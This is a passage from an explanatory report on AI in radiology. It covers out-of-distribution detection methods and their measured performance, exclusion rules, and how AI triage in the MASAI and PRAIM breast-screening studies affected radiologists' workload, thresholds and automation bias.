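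The boundaries between these grades vary from paper to paper. Gutbrod and colleagues count a CT scan of the same patients' brains as near-OOD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) reserves that term for unseen diseases within the same collection of images and treats a change of imaging type as far-OOD. A high score on "near-OOD" images may therefore mean only that the test was easier.

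### How a detector works

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each image a score for how unfamiliar it is and flags those beyond a threshold. Developers can't collect examples of everything that might go wrong, so they often set the threshold using familiar images alone, for instance so that 95% of them pass.

The oldest approach flags images when the model's highest class probability is low. Suppose a chest X-ray model chooses between pneumonia, collapsed lung and normal, and the detector flags any film whose highest probability is below 0.6. It would flag an output of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, but not one of 0.94, 0.04 and 0.02. This takes almost no extra computation, but it is still a measure of the model's uncertainty, and it would not have flagged most of the pig-surgery images that the instrument model called graspers.

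A second approach ignores the model's answer and looks at its features, the list of several hundred numbers to which a neural network reduces an image before it calculates a score. The developer runs the training images through the network and records the average of their features, μ, and their covariance, Σ, which describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. For a new image with features z, the detector calculates the Mahalanobis distance:

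D(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

The covariance matters because some features vary far more than others. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, an image that differs from the average by 10 on the first feature alone has a distance of √(10²/10²) = 1. An image that differs by 5 on the second feature alone has a distance of √(5²/1²) = 5. Straight-line distance would put the first image further away, but many familiar images differ that much on the first feature and almost none differ by 5 on the second. In the one-feature example above, this kind of detector would easily flag the image at x = 10, since the familiar values cluster around 2 and 4.

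The third approach measures reconstruction error. Developers train a separate network, called an autoencoder, to compress familiar images or their features into fewer numbers and then rebuild the original. If ẑ is the rebuilt version of z, the residual is r = z − ẑ, and the detector adds up the squares of its entries:

E(z) = r₁² + r₂² + … + r_d²

The autoencoder has practised only on familiar material, so it should rebuild unfamiliar material badly. However, the sum treats every entry alike, including those where even familiar images have large errors. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, therefore combine the second and third approaches by applying the squared Mahalanobis formula to the residual:

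S(z) = rᵀ Σᵣ⁻¹ r

Here Σᵣ is the covariance of the residuals from familiar images. An error counts more where the autoencoder is normally accurate.

### How well detectors find subtle differences

Di Salvo and colleagues compared these detectors on three kinds of medical image. The table gives each detector's AUC, which measures how well it separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. An AUC of 0.50 is no better than guessing.

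| Unfamiliar images | Highest class probability | Mahalanobis distance | Reconstruction error | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's chest X-rays (trained on adults) | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Tumour cells, different slide scanner | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Tumour cells, other cancers or species | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Cell images from unrelated tests | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
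| Skin lesions of an unseen group | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

Class probability did no better than guessing on three of the five tests. The other methods separated unrelated cell images almost perfectly, but none did much better than chance on the skin lesions. In that test, the unfamiliar images showed moles, melanomas and other lesions that arise from pigment cells, while the familiar ones showed lesions that do not. This test is the most similar of the five to encountering a new disease, because only the diagnosis changes, not the body part or type of image. However, the detectors had only 1,535 varied images to learn from, so a larger training set might have helped.

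Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 detectors on 14 datasets of tumour cells, surgical video and brain scans. On near-OOD images, highest class probability had an average AUC of 0.53 and the standard Mahalanobis distance 0.79. The best method, which combined Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network, reached 0.96. The team warns that this figure may be misleading because the early layers respond to edges and colours, which change with the equipment. The method distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones almost perfectly when tumour cells came from another species, scanner and institution, but did much worse when only the tumour type differed. A hospital using it would therefore detect images from new equipment more reliably than images of new diseases.

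A detector that relies on a model's features can also miss whatever the model has learned to ignore. In the surgical videos, even the best detector had trouble identifying frames with moderate smoke. The smoke was often away from the instruments, and training a model to name instruments does little to make its features reflect such smoke.

Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that the same problem hides small differences in how X-rays are taken. Their method analyses the image without using the model. It uses a Fourier transform to separate each X-ray's coarse patterns (low frequencies) from its fine detail (high frequencies), then groups X-rays with a similar balance of the two. The team trained models on one American collection to detect three chest findings and tested them on four collections.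 The models' accuracy varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size, in some comparisons nearly twice as much.

Models often did much worse on films with rare frequency profiles, but in a few comparisons they did better on these films than on the rest. Radiologists therefore have reason to distrust the AI's accuracy figures when an image is unusual, but the AI's answer may still be right. The software can group images by frequency profile without knowing any diagnoses, but a hospital would need cases with checked diagnoses to learn which groups the AI reads badly.

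Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan provide the clearest figures on CT. They tested detectors meant to flag scans unlike the training data on 2,232 scans, including scans of people with other chest conditions and scans centred on other organs. Their software for outlining lung tumours marked at least one supposed tumour in about 90% of the scans from patients with a pulmonary embolism. The following figures are for detectors set to pass 95% of genuine lung cancer scans.

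| Unfamiliar scans | Missed by Mahalanobis distance | Missed by detector trained on outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney cancer | 3% | 0% |
| Healthy pancreas | 3% | 0% |
| Pulmonary embolism | 45% | 20% |
| Chest scans, COVID-19 negative | 59% | 33% |
| Chest scans, COVID-19 positive | 96% | 26% |
| Breast cancer | 10% | 10% |

The team built the detector in the last column. It takes features from the areas around each supposed tumour and passes them to a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose results the software averages. Unlike the Mahalanobis detector, it learns from examples of unfamiliar scans, and it gave good results after training on as few as 20 of these and 20 lung cancer scans. The last two rows are the fairest test because the detector had not trained on either group. It clearly helped with COVID-19 but not with breast cancer. It did badly when the supposed tumour was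 small (up to about 4 cubic centimetres), missing 69% of such scans in the pulmonary embolism group.

Detection is much easier when the difference is obvious. Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025), in *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*, identified side views among frontal chest X-rays with 97.5% accuracy. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) gives an average AUC of 0.90 for its near-OOD tests. Those tests included whole datasets of other kinds of images, such as chest X-rays, so they were probably easier than finding a disease absent from the training data in an otherwise ordinary scan.

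### Why most warnings are false alarms

If out-of-distribution (OOD) images are rare, most of the images that even a good detector flags will be ordinary. Suppose a hospital performs 10,000 examinations, 100 of them OOD, and its detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It will flag 90 OOD examinations and 495 ordinary ones.

| | OOD | Familiar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
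| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged examinations, about 15%, are out-of-distribution (OOD). If there were 10 OOD examinations instead of 100, the detector would flag about 509 examinations, and fewer than 2% of those would be OOD.

The example overstates how well a detector would catch subtle differences. If all 100 unfamiliar examinations were like the pulmonary embolism scans above, a Mahalanobis detector would catch 55 of them and still raise 495 false alarms, so 10% of its warnings would be correct. With a higher threshold, it would raise fewer false alarms but miss more unfamiliar scans.

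How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after a flag. If the system sends the examination for ordinary human reading, each false alarm adds one reading, and 585 extra readings in 10,000 may be acceptable. If the reviewer sees a warning and has to work out what is strange about the image, roughly six out of seven searches will find nothing. Even when a warning is correct, the AI may still have classified the unfamiliar image correctly.

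### Fixed exclusion rules

Screening programmes also use a cruder filter, a list of examinations that the AI must not read. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested a Google system on past examinations of 50,000 women from two National Health Service (NHS) centres in London. The rules excluded 4,354 women (8.7%) because they had breast implants, had more or fewer than the standard four images, or needed repeat images (a technical recall). The share was similar in GEMINI.

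The exclusion rules reduce how much work the AI can save. The AI replaced the second of two human readers, which halved the number of human readings among the women whose images it could process. The excluded women still needed two human readers, so human readings fell by 46% overall, before counting the extra work of arbitration.

Rules like these have some advantages over a statistical detector. Staff can usually check them from the patient's record or by counting images, and the result doesn't depend on the model's features. A confident score from the model can't override a rule about implants, for example. The reviewer also knows why the examination was sent to them and that it has no AI result.

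However, a rule covers only the problems that someone anticipated. A rare tumour on a standard set of four mammograms would pass every rule on the list. The rules may also exclude many images that the AI would have read correctly. They sent 870 of every 10,000 women to full human reading, more than the 585 flagged in the detector example. Warren and colleagues left the excluded women out of their accuracy results, so the study can't show how well two human readers did on them.

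### What the reviewer is told

When software does process an unfamiliar image, a warning would help the reviewer, but it is unclear how many products give one. Harrison.ai says its system rejects inputs it identifies as out-of-distribution (OOD) and withholds the result. The company hasn't yet measured how reliable its confidence signals are, and the apple test shows why that reliability matters.

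Some products label individual findings as uncertain. The fracture software in the study below marks each suspected fracture as certain or doubtful. This could help with an ambiguous crack in a bone, but it doesn't show whether the software has missed any fractures or whether the patient resembles those in the training data. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* notes that there are few guidelines or established practices for warning doctors when a model's output on a particular case is less reliable than usual.

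### Radiologists reading an unfamiliar disease

Osteogenesis imperfecta is a genetic disease that makes bones fragile and affects about one person in 10,000. Repeated fractures and healing leave bones with unusual shapes, which can hide new breaks. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025), Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues tested how radiologists read such X-rays with and without a commercial AI. They knew of no earlier study of fracture AI in people with this disease.

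The AI, made by the French company Milvue, was trained on more than 600,000 chest and bone X-rays. According to the company, 8.2% of the training data came from children aged 12 or under and 13% from people aged 13 to 25. But the model had no specific training on fragile bones.

The team collected 336 images from 107 examinations of 48 children at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. Two senior paediatric radiologists agreed on the correct answers, identifying 206 fractures, about four-fifths of which were already healing. Seven other radiologists first marked the fractures they saw without AI's help, then marked the same images again at least eight weeks later with the AI's output available.

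| | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per examination | 83.4% | 90.7% | 74.8% |
| Share of individual fractures found | 79.9% | 77.1% | 61.2% |
| False fracture marks | 59 | 36 | 62 |

The AI alone did worse than in earlier tests, including one in which it was 90.1% accurate in adults. Pauling and colleagues think the disease probably explains this, but they had no comparison group of children without it.

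At least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the AI 86 times, and they were right 76 times. The AI had missed a fracture in 52 of those 76 disagreements and marked one that wasn't there in the other 24. This is good evidence that specialists have knowledge of these bones that the model lacks. It doesn't show that they overrule the AI when it is wrong, because the comparison used their first readings, made before they saw its output.

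The second readings are more relevant to that question, and the results are mixed. Radiologists became more accurate per examination even though the tool was less accurate than they were. They also agreed with each other more. Their average kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, rose from 0.52 to 0.74 per examination. Much of the improvement came from removing false marks. Radiologists alone tended to mark too many fractures, perhaps because missing one in these children seems so serious, and they often reconsidered when the AI had not marked one.

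On average, each radiologist added correct marks for 19 fractures in the second round, after seeing the AI's output, but deleted 25 correct marks from the first. Of those 25 deletions, 16 matched the AI's output. The AI missed all three fractures in a 15-year-old boy's left leg, and some radiologists then removed their correct marks for two of them. In another child, the AI mistook a growth plate (the zone where a young bone lengthens) for a fracture. None of the seven radiologists marked it, before or after seeing the AI's output.

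Higher agreement between radiologists is a doubtful benefit on these images. Radiologists who see the same AI output will agree more often whether that output is right or wrong, so if it misses a fracture, a second radiologist is less likely to find it.

The study can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of reading the images twice, because every radiologist used the AI in the second round and no control group reread the images without it. Nearly a third of the changes to individual fracture marks went against the AI's output, so radiologists evidently changed their minds for other reasons too. The sample was small, and some of the 48 children appeared more than once. The radiologists also lacked the earlier images and clinical details they would normally consult.

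The study's conditions also made it easier to distrust the AI. All seven radiologists had a special interest in children's imaging, knew that researchers were studying them and saw only patients with this disease. In an emergency department, one such child's X-ray might appear among thousands of ordinary ones, and the person reading it might have little experience with fragile bones.

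## What reviewers' work becomes when AI removes the easy cases

How a radiologist reads one image depends partly on the other images in the worklist, and AI triage changes that mix. The best evidence on the new mix comes from two large breast-screening studies, the Swedish trial MASAI and the German study PRAIM. Radiologists in both studies still opened every mammogram, so neither study removed the easy cases entirely. But the software sorted women into groups with very different cancer rates, and radiologists could see at least part of that sorting as they read. We can also calculate from the published counts what would remain if the easiest group were removed.

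### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The software, Transpara, gave examinations in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software could not score about 0.7% of examinations, and these had standard double reading.

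Radiologists saw the score in the worklist and beside the images. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas after first reading the images without them. The riskiest 1.2% of examinations carried an extra flag, with an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group to read.

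| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings, including arbitration | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Share of women sent to arbitration | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Recall rate | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
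| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group. Arbitration hardly increased, although it can increase considerably when the AI replaces the second reader and its disagreements with the first need settling.

The last three rows come from the final analysis by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would become more common with so much less human reading, and its designers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This is good evidence against a large increase, but the apparent fall of 12% could be chance. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported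 Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

The rise in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks, because most of it comes from cancers that would not have been diagnosed before the next screening round. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening (338 against 262), but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Hernström and colleagues report that the extra cancers found at screening were mostly small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. Finding them early may well help, though some might never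 have harmed the woman.

Radiologists rejected many of the software's warnings. The software gave the top score to 7.2% of examinations, but radiologists recalled only 2.1% of women. They recalled only 38.9% of those with the extra flag, even though the instruction was to recall them.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues break down the AI group by score.

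| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

Of the 2,875 examinations that scored 10, 490 had the extra flag. Radiologists recalled 189 of the women with flagged examinations, and 136 of them had cancer, so screening found cancer in more than a quarter of the 490. Among examinations that scored 1 to 7, radiologists found about one cancer for every 5,000 they read.

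Every woman's images still went to a radiologist, but in the AI group two people read the riskiest examinations and one read the rest, so the average reading was more likely to involve a cancer. Excluding arbitration, about 10.6 of every 1,000 readings in that group were of a woman whose cancer was detected at screening, about twice the 5.1 in the other group.

### The PRAIM study

PRAIM was larger but observational, meaning that women were not randomly assigned to AI or ordinary reading. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 who were screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of the team worked for Vara, which makes the software.

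Two of the study's 119 radiologists read each examination independently. Each could choose between Vara's viewer, which showed the AI's output, and the site's usual viewer, which did not. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of the two used Vara's viewer. The AI group included 260,739 women, and both radiologists used Vara's viewer for 107,769 of them. The other 201,079 women formed the control group.

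The software tagged 56.7% of all examinations as normal. In another 1.5%, the score was high enough to trigger the safety net if the radiologist called the examination normal. The remaining 42% or so had no AI verdict.

Radiologists using the AI spent a median of 16 seconds reading an examination tagged normal, 30 seconds on one without a verdict and 99 seconds on a safety-net examination. Safety-net examinations take longer partly because a radiologist who gets an alert has to go back to images they thought they had finished reading and look at a marked area.

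In the AI group, 3,959 examinations had scores high enough for the safety net. In 1,726 of them, the radiologist had already judged the images suspicious, so no alert appeared. The other 2,233 produced an alert, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of these and rejected 1,156. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and the diagnosis of 204 cancers, 142 of them invasive.

That is about one cancer for every 11 alerts, a high yield for screening. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers. This is probably true of many, but a second radiologist also read each examination and might have caught some without the alert.

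Radiologists also sent 8,032 examinations in the AI group to arbitration although the AI had tagged them normal. These led to 1,905 recalls, 82 biopsies and 20 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 400 arbitrations. The control group had fewer normal-tagged examinations, but radiologists found more cancers among them (25 in 107,164, against 20 in 154,891 in the AI group). The cancer counts are small and radiologists chose which viewer to use, but the difference is what one would expect if a "normal" tag made some readers look less carefully.

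The outcome of the 1,156 rejected alerts is unknown. Each rejection may have spared a healthy woman a recall, or it may have missed a cancer that both the software and a second look had raised as a possibility. Eisemann and colleagues planned to find out by following the women for two to three years. By February 2026, three years had passed since the last women were screened, but no results appear to have been published by early December.

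The closest available evidence is about suspicions raised by people. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* examined a programme with independent double reading. Women whose examinations were dismissed at arbitration had higher odds of a later cancer than women whose examinations both readers had called normal. If the same holds for software alerts, some of the 1,156 women will have had cancer at or before a later screening. The number depends on how often the radiologists had good reasons for rejecting an alert.

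### How the choice of viewer biased PRAIM

Radiologists could see the "normal" tag in the worklist before they opened the images or chose a viewer. Some read all the normal-tagged examinations in Vara's viewer, which had a separate list for reading them quickly, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer could not enlarge all four images together for part of the study, and because arbitration was easier if both readers had marked their findings in the same program.

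This habit moved easy examinations into the AI group and cancers into the control group. Suppose a pair of radiologists reads 1,000 examinations, of which the AI tags 600 as normal. They use the AI viewer for 80% of the tagged examinations and 40% of the others. The AI group then has 480 tagged and 160 untagged examinations, and the control group has 120 tagged and 240 untagged. If screening finds cancer in 0.2 per 1,000 tagged examinations and 14 per 1,000 untagged ones, the detection rate is 3.7 per 1,000 in the AI group and 9.4 in the control group. The AI seems to have made detection much worse, even though it had no effect.

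The researchers could correct for this because the software had scored every woman, including those in the control group. For each examination, they estimated the probability that it would be read with AI, given which radiologists were reading and whether the AI had tagged it normal. They then weighted each examination by the probability that it would have ended up in the other group. In the example, tagged examinations get a weight of 0.2 in the AI group and 0.8 in the control group, so the 480 and the 120 each count as 96. Untagged examinations get weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so they also count as 96 in each group. Both groups are now half tagged and half untagged, with the same detection rate of 7.1 per 1,000.

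The real imbalance was smaller (59.4% of the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% of the control group), but the correction still changed the results.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

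After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The finding on recalls depends entirely on the adjustment, because the unadjusted difference is in the opposite direction.

The weighting treated all examinations without a normal tag alike, so it could not correct for radiologists choosing the viewer according to how suspicious the images looked. When the team repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, the difference in detection shrank to 0.8%, as expected. But the interval around that figure runs from about −10% to +12%, so a moderate bias remains possible. MASAI is more reliable evidence on whether AI helps, because it randomised women. It found a larger increase in detection and no significant change in recalls. PRAIM is more useful for its counts, which show in detail who is in each group.

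### The caseload without the normal examinations

Under autonomous triage, radiologists would no longer read the examinations that the AI tags normal. PRAIM's counts, combined across both study groups, show the mix of examinations that would remain.

| Per 1,000 examinations | All | Tagged normal | Not tagged normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to arbitration | 118 | 51 | 204 |
| Recalled | 41.9 | 11.7 | 81.4 |
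| Biopsy | 10.4 | 0.6 | 23.3 |
| Cancer detected | 6.2 | 0.17 | 14.2 |

The last row is calculated from 45 cancers among 262,055 tagged examinations and 2,836 among the other 199,763. A radiologist now reads about 160 examinations for each cancer the programme detects, and would read about 70 if AI removed the tagged examinations. One in five of the remaining examinations would go to arbitration, up from about one in eight or nine.

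Still, more than 98% of the women on the new worklist would have no detected cancer. A much larger share of their images than before would show a shadow, a patch of calcium or dense tissue that reviewers have to think about.

These figures exclude cancers that nobody detected. This matters most in the normal-tagged column, where radiologists spent the least time looking and few cancers were counted. If another 100 women in that column had a cancer that everyone missed, its rate would rise from 0.17 to 0.55 per 1,000. Another 100 among the remaining examinations would raise the rate there only from 14.2 to 14.7. The estimate for the reviewers' new caseload is therefore fairly reliable, but 0.17 is a minimum for the rate of cancer in the examinations that would go unread.

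Removing the 57% of examinations tagged normal would cut reading time by about 43%, because they are faster to read than the rest. The mean reading time was 39 seconds for examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds for the others. (Means are well above the medians because a few examinations take very long.) At those speeds, one radiologist would need about 14.2 hours to read 1,000 examinations, including 6.1 hours for the 567 tagged normal.

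Radiologists would also read fewer examinations in an hour, about 54 instead of 70, but 11 of them would go to arbitration instead of eight, and four or five women would be recalled instead of three. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the untagged examinations at the same speed if the list contained nothing else. Eisemann and colleagues measured times only in the AI group, where readers knew the tags, so the time saved compared with reading without any AI could be larger.

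The team simulated this arrangement by counting every normal-tagged examination as negative. Detection in the AI group remained 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls fell to 15% below the control group's. Recalls fell mostly because women with normal-tagged examinations, who seldom turned out to have cancer, were no longer recalled. But the simulation used the radiologists' actual decisions on the remaining examinations, so its results depend on the assumption that radiologists would read the same way if a larger share of their cases were cancers.

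### How a higher cancer rate affects readers

Psychologists have good reason to doubt that assumption. People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. In a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. The same paper cites older radiology experiments in which readers found a smaller share of lung clots and wrist fractures when these were less common.

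The two main explanations are that people stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything, as *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes, and that they demand stronger evidence before calling an ambiguous shape a target. In effect, a human reader has an operating point, just as the software does, and it moves with the expected rate of disease. A caseload with a higher proportion of cancers should then produce fewer misses and more false alarms, without changing the reader's ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue. In a radiology laboratory, Gur and colleagues found that changing the prevalence left the AUC, a measure of that ability, unchanged.

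The closest thing to a test in real screening predates modern AI. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancers, to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital over nine months. The old mammograms were disguised, and no radiologist reported recognising any of them. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single laboratory session of about three hours.

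The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers in the clinic, where about 1% of examinations showed cancer, and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory, where half did. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, but that difference could be chance. The settings differed in more than prevalence, since the laboratory readers knew that they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on the answer. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, if anything.

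In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) found a larger shift. They had three breast radiologists double-read 758 Swedish screening examinations, with arbitration. Half the examinations came from women diagnosed with cancer within two years, but nobody told the radiologists how common cancer was. The radiologists read the set first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with a commercial system's scores and marks.

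| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |

The study radiologists found 75 more of the 379 cancers than the original screening did, but they also called back 118 more of the 379 healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how many cancers there were and lowered their threshold without realising it. The comparison is imperfect because different people did the original readings, with access to earlier images and the woman's symptoms.

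Seeing the AI's output moved the radiologists part of the way back towards the specificity of ordinary screening. The AI's threshold came from an earlier study, which chose it to match the average radiologist's specificity in that setting. With the AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed. A programme that sends reviewers a higher proportion of cancers may therefore need to reconsider the threshold of any AI that advises them, because a threshold chosen for ordinary screening can lead them to drop correct recalls.

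Despite the opposite pattern in the galaxy experiment, the ordinary prevalence effect is the better supported prediction for radiologists.

The effect of cancer prevalence on reviewers' thresholds is probably smaller under AI triage, because the experiments used far more extreme mixtures of cases than triage would produce. Evans's team raised the cancer rate in the clinic from 0.3% to about 1% by inserting study cases, and judged that change too small to affect how radiologists read. Removing PRAIM's normal-tagged examinations would raise the rate of detected cancer from 0.6% to 1.4%, which is a slightly larger increase in percentage points but a smaller one in proportion (about 2.3 times the old rate, compared with more than three times). On this evidence, removing the easy cases from a general worklist should not alter reviewers' thresholds much.

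A worklist that contains only the most suspicious cases could help radiologists miss fewer cancers. MASAI used one list for single reading and another, high-risk list for double reading. Cancer was detected in 7% of examinations on the high-risk list and in 28% of the flagged examinations on that list. In the laboratory, raising prevalence from 1% to 10% roughly halved the share of targets that people missed. If the same happened to radiologists, their sensitivity would improve on the high-risk list, which contains most of the cancers.

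The low-risk list should have the opposite effect, since a radiologist who opens an examination with a score of 3 knows that it almost certainly shows no cancer. Lång and colleagues, who designed MASAI, write that they hoped to exploit this bias so that readers would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk examinations and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones.

MASAI's overall results are compatible with that plan but do not confirm it. Marks around suspicious areas could have produced the extra detections without any change in the readers' thresholds. Because the software did not score the control group's images during the trial, nobody could compare how radiologists read low-risk examinations with and without knowing the score. In January 2026, Lång told Allegretto (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*) that the team was running the same software on those images to make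 this comparison. If the team can separate the prevalence effect from the effect of the marks, this will be the first direct measurement of the prevalence effect in a randomised trial of AI triage.

### Time, fatigue and burnout

MASAI did not record reading times. Lång and colleagues assumed 50 examinations an hour and estimated that the 36,886 fewer readings in the interim analysis saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work. That assumption is generous because the readings that disappeared were second readings of examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and reading times in PRAIM suggest that radiologists spend the least time on examinations they believe to be normal. The remaining work includes two readings of every high-risk examination, so the saving in hours was probably below 44%.

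It is harder to say whether a denser caseload is more tiring. Studies of vigilance, in which people watch a display for a rare signal, find that attention drifts when little happens. Removing normal examinations might help, because findings that need a decision would come up more often. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those studies vanish after a moment, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, so a radiologist whose attention lapses can look again.

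On the other hand, easy examinations may give radiologists a rest. In PRAIM, a radiologist could read several normal-tagged examinations in the time one safety-net alert took. A day without them would contain more close comparisons, more arbitration and more decisions that frighten a healthy woman if they are wrong. The evidence discussed earlier that radiologists' accuracy falls during the working day comes from ordinary caseloads and doesn't separate the effect of hard cases from that of long hours. Neither MASAI nor PRAIM included fatigue among its outcomes, so for now any claim that triage tires reviewers, or spares them, is an inference.

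*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* cites one study in which the workload of on-call emergency radiologists quadrupled between 2006 and 2020, and another in which the billed work of more than 35,000 academic radiologists in the United States rose by 60% between 2008 and 2020. It links this growth to rising burnout and presents AI that rules out normal mammograms as a way to relieve it. Because these figures measure total work, they give reason to expect relief if radiologists use the time saved to go home earlier or be with patients. But a hospital short of staff is likely to fill that time with other examinations, and reviewers would then work as long as before on harder cases.

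### Practice with normal images

Radiologists learn what disease looks like partly by learning how much healthy people vary. If software reported every clearly normal examination, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would read about 2,200 from the same group of women, and almost none of those would be clearly normal. The remaining healthy women would be a skewed sample, because the software would have left their images for the radiologist when something looked unusual.

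Experienced readers might lose some of their sense of how much normal images vary, or come to expect a problem in every image. Trainees may be at greater risk, because they would never have developed that sense. Readers in some programmes could also see too few examinations to stay in practice, unless fewer people did the reading.

MASAI and PRAIM can't test any of this, because their radiologists kept reading normal examinations throughout. Fourteen of the 16 MASAI readers also had more than five years' experience of screening, and only those with more than two years in breast imaging could read alone. Lång and colleagues expect that programmes will have to revise the qualifications for single reading with AI, and note that their results may not apply where readers are less experienced.

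The MASAI radiologists may have become better at working with the software. Detection was 20% higher with AI in the interim analysis and 29% higher in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that readers grew used to the system and trusted it more as they learned which recalled women had cancer. Chance could also explain the difference, since both figures have wide margins of error. Even if radiologists did get better at reading with AI, they could have become worse at reading without it, a skill they would need whenever the software failed or a site returned to full human reading. To find out, a programme would have to test the same radiologists without AI at intervals over several years.

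The method Evans and colleagues used would suit such a test. They proposed routinely inserting old examinations with known outcomes into the worklist to check individual readers or a whole practice. Under autonomous triage, the inserted cases could include plainly normal mammograms as well as cancers. Each inserted case would add a reading and so take up some of the time that triage had saved.

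## When the AI misses a finding and the reviewer misses it too

In experiments, radiologists find fewer of the cancers that an AI has missed when they can see its output than when they read alone. This form of automation bias is hard to notice in practice because a woman whose cancer the AI and the radiologist both miss gets a normal result, and usually nobody looks at her images again until she has symptoms or her next screen is due.

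### How a normal result changes the reading

To find a cancer, a radiologist has to look at the right part of the image, keep searching long enough to get there, and judge what they see to be suspicious. The AI's output can affect all three.

Marks on an image attract attention. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), an eye-tracking study of 12 radiologists, readers with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. They also found cancer more accurately, so searching this way helped when the AI marked the right places, but it would make a cancer elsewhere in the breast easier to miss.

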